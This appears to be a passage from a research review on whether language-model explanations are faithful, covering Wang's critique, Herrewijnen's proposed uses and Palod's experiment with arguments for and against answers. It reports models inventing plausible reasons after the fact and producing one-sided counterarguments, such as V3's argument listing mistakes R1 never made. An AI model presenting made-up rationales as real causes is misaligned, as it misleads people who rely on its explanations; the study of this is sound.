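Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers should credit a language model only with what their evidence supports. Wang distinguishes between predicting a human decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Readers' ratings of plausibility are evidence that a model can produce plausible rationales, but not that it has found the cause of the decision. A system that is given the decision and then makes up reasons for it could earn the same ratings.

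The argument applies equally to a model's own predictions. V3 was such a system, and people found its one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time. Wang still sees uses for plausible rationales, including communicating a possible reason and suggesting hypotheses. For example, a developer who reads that praise for the acting outweighed the complaint about the plot can delete the praise and see whether the label changes.

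Herrewijnen and colleagues propose three uses for language models. A model could translate the output of a faithful method into plain language, such as "The label depends mainly on the actor's name" for the name model. It could give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to her. Several models could also generate arguments for different positions so that a group considers more options. They warn that a model may omit or invent causes when it translates, and recommend checking the result separately.

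Their rule against acting on unfaithful explanations seems right for the translation, which is meant to describe a classifier. But it seems too strict for the doctor, who needs the evidence to be true and relevant to the patient. It matters much less to her whether that evidence also caused the model's output.

Palod and colleagues' experiment gives some support for showing people arguments for and against an answer, but mainly when they need help. Among participants who said they couldn't solve a problem, 57% of judgements were correct with both arguments, compared with 47% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 62% were correct with both arguments and 80% without them. The subgroups are small, but arguments against a right answer could well make someone who knows it doubt it. For one integral that R1 solved correctly, V3's argument against the answer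 mostly listed mistakes a solver might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without evidence that R1 had made any of them.
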